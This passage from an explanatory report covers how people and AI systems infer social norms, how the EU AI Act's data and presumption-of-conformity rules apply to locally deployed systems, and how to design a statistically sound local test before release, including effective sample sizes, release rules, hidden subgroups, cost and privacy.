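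P(norm, desires | actions) ∝ P(norm) × Π P(desire_i | norm) × P(action_i | desire_i, norm)

Because everyone shares the norm, each new person provides evidence about it. Reprimands are especially informative. In the experiment, 200 Americans judged stories about trays and litter. They became less confident that a norm existed when someone broke it, and more confident again when a stranger objected. For litter, the full model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with people's judgements, compared with 0.77 for a version that included only desires. For trays, both versions reached 0.94. The study concerns how Americans reason about familiar norms, so it supports the idea but doesn't show that a machine could learn unfamiliar ones.

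*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) gives artificial agents a similar ability. The agents assume that others know the norms and generally follow them. This makes the calculation manageable, but it could lead the agents to mistake a common habit for a rule. If everyone leaves the last portion because the food is bad, such an agent might conclude that eating it is forbidden. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) finds that language models can also infer norms over repeated interactions. Most of the models tested came closer to the reference norms for France and China than to those for Japan and New Zealand.

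Some researchers write the inferred norms down as explicit rules, an approach that *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews. Local people could read and correct a rule such as "guests must leave the last portion" more easily than a number inside a reward function. The developer would still have to decide what the assistant does when a rule conflicts with the user's wishes. For example, a hungry guest may want the last portion but also want help being polite and refusing it.

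## Testing on local people before release: European law and what a sound test needs

In most of the cases so far, a developer could have found the error by testing the system on people in the place where it would be used. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will soon require something close to this for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act does not specify how to run such a test, and a badly designed one can miss a large error.

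### What the law asks of the data

Article 10 of the Act sets conditions for the data that a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) uses to train, validate and test the system. Under paragraph 4, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must take into account what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to be used. For example, a tool that flags workers for taking unusual breaks would need data on when people eat lunch in the country where it will be used. The duty applies only as far as the system's purpose requires, so a tool that checks whether a diploma is genuine might need no data on daily routines.

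Other paragraphs of the article support this duty by requiring providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and to identify gaps that prevent compliance. Where applicable, the data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. If a system uses hand-written rules instead of a trained model, these conditions apply only to its test data.

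Under Article 42(1), authorities must presume that a system complies with Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting of use, according to the European Commission's *Article 42* page. This condition nearly repeats the duty in Article 10(4), so the presumption probably mainly affects who has to prove compliance. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, for technical standards, a presumption of conformity leaves public authorities to disprove compliance, and the presumption in Article 42 presumably works the same way. Commission slides from 2021, available from the civil liberties group Statewatch, include what appears to be the same rule and give its aim as due consideration of the "specific European setting".

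The presumption depends on where the data come from, regardless of how well the system works. In the phone study of daily activities, a model trained on Italians worked better for new Danish users than one trained on Danes. If a high-risk system produced the same result, the provider of the Danish-trained model could rely on the presumption in Denmark, while the provider of the better, Italian-trained model would have to argue that its data suited Danish users. The Act's separate accuracy requirement reduces this problem, but the presumption is not evidence that a system works.

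### Which systems and from when

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two situations, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration. The second can apply to AI that forms part of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as AI-based medical software. The Act imposes no such data duty on most other AI systems.

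Most of the systems in the earlier cases would therefore fall outside Article 10(4). Taxi and sales forecasts are in neither annex. Annex III includes safety components in electricity supply and road traffic. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes components meant only to improve efficiency or convenience, so an ordinary forecast of electricity demand would probably not count. The amended Act groups emotion recognition with biometric systems, so a mood app that relies on location and app use may fall outside too. Self-driving cars come under Section B of Annex I, whose products follow the laws of their own sectors. Those laws should in time include requirements matching Article 10.

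The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table gives the dates now in force, from the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| System | When Article 10 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications | from 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical software | from 2 August 2028 |
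| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and machinery | not directly |
| Systems already on the market when the duty starts | only after a significant change in design |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | by 2 August 2030 in any case |

The exemption for older systems covers every unit of the same type and model, as long as one unit was lawfully on the EU market in time. A provider that started selling a recruitment tool in Denmark in November 2027 could apparently start selling it in Greece in 2029 without meeting Article 10, if the design stayed the same. The postponement does not cover Article 42, so since August 2026 providers have had a presumption of compliance with a duty that does not yet bind them.

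### Standards still in draft

Neither article specifies how many local people a provider must test, or which groups. The law leaves those details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow the standards, but those that do gain a separate presumption of conformity. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the two bodies missed the August 2025 deadline.

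The two drafts most relevant here are prEN 18284, on dataset quality, and prEN 18283, on bias. The first will define ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed both as under development in July 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the bias draft opened for public comment in October. The same month, the EU's Official Journal cited the first finished standard for the Act, but it covers companies' quality management.

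*Standardised bias?*, an analysis of these bodies' role, argues that the Act leaves them to settle difficult questions of value as well as technical ones. One such question is how much worse a system may perform for a minority. The public can also see little of how these questions are being settled. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

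A provider that has to comply by December 2027 needs to plan a test before the final text is available. The design below, based on the failures in the earlier cases, is one way to meet the duty.

### Checks with little or no local data

A developer can start with a leave-one-country-out test, which uses data the developer already has. Each round trains the model on all the countries but one and tests it on the one left out. The people tested should not appear in the training data, and every round needs the same amount of training data, so that a drop in performance caused by a smaller sample isn't mistaken for one caused by the change of country. The worst result matters more than the average, because the next country may resemble the worst one.

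This test can reveal only differences that exist among the countries in the data. The phone project, for example, included no country that rests on Friday. Before choosing the countries, the developer should list how the new country might differ, such as in its weekend, festivals, mealtimes and working hours, and check that the data include each difference.

Local people should also review what the test counts as a correct answer. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way*, imagine a developer who takes an educational tool to Indian villages. The tool measures success by individual achievement, but the pupils value working together, so the scores mislead him. Similarly, if a test of daily activities had no category for worship, it would record a mosque visit as something else, and a system that made the same mistake could score well.

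The developer then needs a simple local model for comparison, as in the taxi study. This could be a table of the most common activity for each weekday and hour, built from some local people's diaries and tested on others'. If an expensive imported system can't predict better than the table, the developer has little reason to release it. Even if it does, a stronger local model may still do better. The developer can also use the same local answers to split the error into covariate shift and concept shift.

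### What 6,424 reports are worth

The precision of a local test depends more on how many people take part than on how many answers they give. In the mood study by Kalpande and colleagues, the Danish data consist of 6,424 reports from 17 people. Reports from one person are not independent, because a system that misreads someone's routine on Monday will probably misread it on Tuesday. A measured accuracy of 80% would therefore have a wider margin of error than the 1 percentage point or so, at the 95% level, that 6,424 independent reports would give.

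A standard formula converts the reports into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of reports, m is the average number per person, and r is the correlation between the system being right on one report and on another from the same person. In Denmark m is 6,424 / 17, or about 378. With r = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 377 × 0.1, or about 38.7, so the 6,424 reports are worth about 166 independent ones. The margin of error is then

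1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 166) = 0.061

or about 6 points. An accuracy of 80% in Denmark would be hard to tell apart from one of 75% or 85%.

Setting r = 0.1 assumes that the system's accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of about 13 points, which is plausible for something as personal as mood. The margin would be about 2 points with r = 0.01 and about 10 points with r = 0.3. A developer can estimate r from a small pilot. The formula also assumes that everyone sends a similar number of reports, and the true margin is wider if a few people supply most of them.

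The table applies the same calculation, with r = 0.1 and an accuracy of 80%, to all six countries in the study.

| Country | People | Reports | Worth in independent reports | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 52 | 18,832 | 507 | 3.5 points |
| China | 38 | 11,523 | 369 | 4.1 points |
| Paraguay | 22 | 6,467 | 213 | 5.4 points |
| Mexico | 19 | 8,400 | 186 | 5.7 points |
| India | 19 | 3,071 | 180 | 5.8 points |
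| Denmark | 17 | 6,424 | 166 | 6.1 points |

India had fewer than half as many reports as Denmark, but its margin of error is slightly smaller because it had two more participants. Having the 17 Danes keep their diaries for another year would barely reduce Denmark's margin, since even an unlimited number of reports from them would be equivalent to only 17 / 0.1 = 170 independent ones.

Halving the Danish margin to 3 points takes about 683 independent reports. A developer could get the equivalent from 130 people who each answer ten times, or 1,300 reports in all, about a fifth of the Danish total. With fewer than 69 people, no number of reports would be enough. Narrowing the margin doesn't correct for who takes part. If all 130 are students at one university, the test will measure accuracy precisely for those students but provide little information about accuracy for their parents.

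### Weekdays and festivals

The developer should spread the ten answers over different weekdays and several weeks, then report each weekday separately. About 186 of the 1,300 reports would fall on each day, giving a margin of about 6 points at an accuracy of 80%. That is too wide to detect small differences between days, but a fall to 10%, as on Fridays in the invented example of the shifted weekend, would be too large to be explained by chance.

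Festivals are harder to test because everyone experiences the same one at once. A forecast that has the date of Eid wrong will be wrong for most people who celebrate it. If the system's successes on two people during the same festival correlate at 0.05, a million people would give only as much information as 1 / 0.05 = 20 independent answers, with a margin of more than 17 points. Narrowing that margin would require testing over more festivals, since adding participants would barely change it.

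A developer therefore needs records from several years or several festivals. It can train the system on the earlier occurrences and hold out all of the latest one for testing, along with the days before and after, when behaviour may also be unusual. Traffic counts or electricity demand can cover years before the developer arrived, but they show only how many people changed their routine, not which people did.

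The Act's rules for trials on the public make this planning necessary. According to the European Commission, providers can test a high-risk system in real-world conditions for up to six months, extendable by another six. A six-month trial that began just after Ramadan would end before the next one. Participants must give informed consent, and the provider must delete their data afterwards, so it couldn't reuse their answers to check a later version.

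### A rule for not releasing

A developer who has spent months on a system will be tempted to dismiss a poor result for Fridays as noise, so the developer should write down before the test which results would stop the release. One possible rule allows release only if the whole 95% interval lies above a minimum accuracy, here 75%. The table shows roughly how often systems with different true accuracies would pass.

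| True accuracy | Passes with 17 people (Danish data) | Passes with 130 people, ten reports each |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4% | 3% |
| 80% | 38% | 89% |
| 85% | 93% | nearly always |

Under this rule, a small test mostly harms the developer, because a system that is good enough often fails it. The opposite rule, which blocks release only when the whole interval lies below 75%, puts the risk on users. With the Danish sample, a system that was right only 70% of the time would be released in about 72% of tests, and the developer would have no reason to recruit more people.

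The strict rule is too demanding for single weekdays, where the margin is 6 points even with 130 people. A sensible compromise is to apply the strict rule to overall accuracy and the lenient one to each day. The weekday check would almost never block a system that was right 80% of the time every day. If accuracy fell to 60% on Fridays, the check would block the system about 99% of the time. A third condition could limit how far the system may fall behind the simple local model.

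The 75% minimum is only an example. A tool that helps decide who gets a job needs a higher minimum than an app that suggests when to exercise, and the developer has an interest in setting it low. National bodies that enforce equality law may be able to check the choice, because the amended Act lets them request the documentation they need from the authority that supervises the market. A dated, written rule would show them whether the developer changed the minimum after seeing the results.

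### The cost of testing everywhere

Developers may object that they can't afford such a test in every country. Testing 130 people in each of the EU's 27 member states would take 3,510 participants. The phone project paid Italian students 20 euros each for a much longer diary. At that rate, payments would total about 70,000 euros, though ten answers should cost less than a diary. Recruitment, translation and staff would add much more, especially if the share of invited people who take part is as low as in the phone project.

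That is a modest sum for a large company but could stop a small one from entering a minor market. A developer could spend the money where the risk is highest, starting with the countries where the system did worst in the leave-one-country-out test or those that differ most from the training data, and release the system elsewhere only after testing there. Local data can also improve the system, which offsets part of the cost. Mihalcea and colleagues cite evidence that even small amounts of diverse data can raise performance.

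Companies could also share the expense. Article 10 lets a provider meet the requirement for representative data through a combination of datasets, so several providers could use one public panel of local people and add only what their own product needs. Government institutes would be well placed to host the panel, since they already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which the EU takes part. If each institute collected answers in its own country and kept them secret, developers couldn't train on them. Such training may have inflated scores on the public questions about everyday life.

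### Countries and the groups inside them

A test organised by country may treat a farmer in Sicily and a banker in Milan as the same kind of user. Mihalcea and colleagues point out that people often belong to more than one culture. Article 10(4) doesn't require a division by country, since a "behavioural" or "contextual" setting could be a night shift or a mountain village. Countries are still a useful starting point because public holidays, school hours and labour law are often national. The developer can recruit by country and then compare regions, age groups, and towns with villages.

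Some groups will match none of these labels. Suppose a system is right 84.4% of the time for nine-tenths of people and 40% of the time for the remaining tenth, who work nights. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it would probably pass the test with 130 people. The weekday results would also look normal if night workers were spread evenly over the week.

Individual results can reveal the problem even if nobody has been labelled by group. In a test of 130 people with ten reports each, about 12 people would have five or fewer correct predictions, and about 11 of them would be night workers. The developer could ask these 12 people what their days have in common. The release rule could also limit the share of people for whom the system is right at most half the time. The gap between night workers and everyone else would by itself produce a correlation within people (r) of 0.11, so a high r in the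 pilot is a reason to look for a hidden group.

This works only if members of the group take part. A random sample of 17 people has a 17% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. For a group that makes up a hundredth, even a sample of 130 has a 27% chance of including nobody. Groups that distrust researchers or don't own a suitable phone are even more likely to be absent, so the developer would have to recruit them deliberately.

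### Privacy

Looking for hidden groups can mean asking people about their religion or health, which EU law protects as sensitive data. For example, a developer might need to know which participants fast to learn whether a system misjudges them during Ramadan. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendments added, allows this when it is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do. The developer must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. These limits protect participants, but they could prevent an outside auditor from repeating the analysis.

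Daily routines are private even without such labels. Kalpande and colleagues' features include latitude and longitude, which could often reveal where a person lives. Partly for this reason, they propose federated learning, which shares a model's weights instead of the raw data, but a test can share even less. The phone can compare the system's prediction with the owner's answer and send back only the weekday, whether the prediction was right, and a random code that links one person's reports. The developer needs that code to calculate r and to find the people for whom the system keeps failing. The developer could ask them for interviews through the app, and they could decline without revealing who they are.
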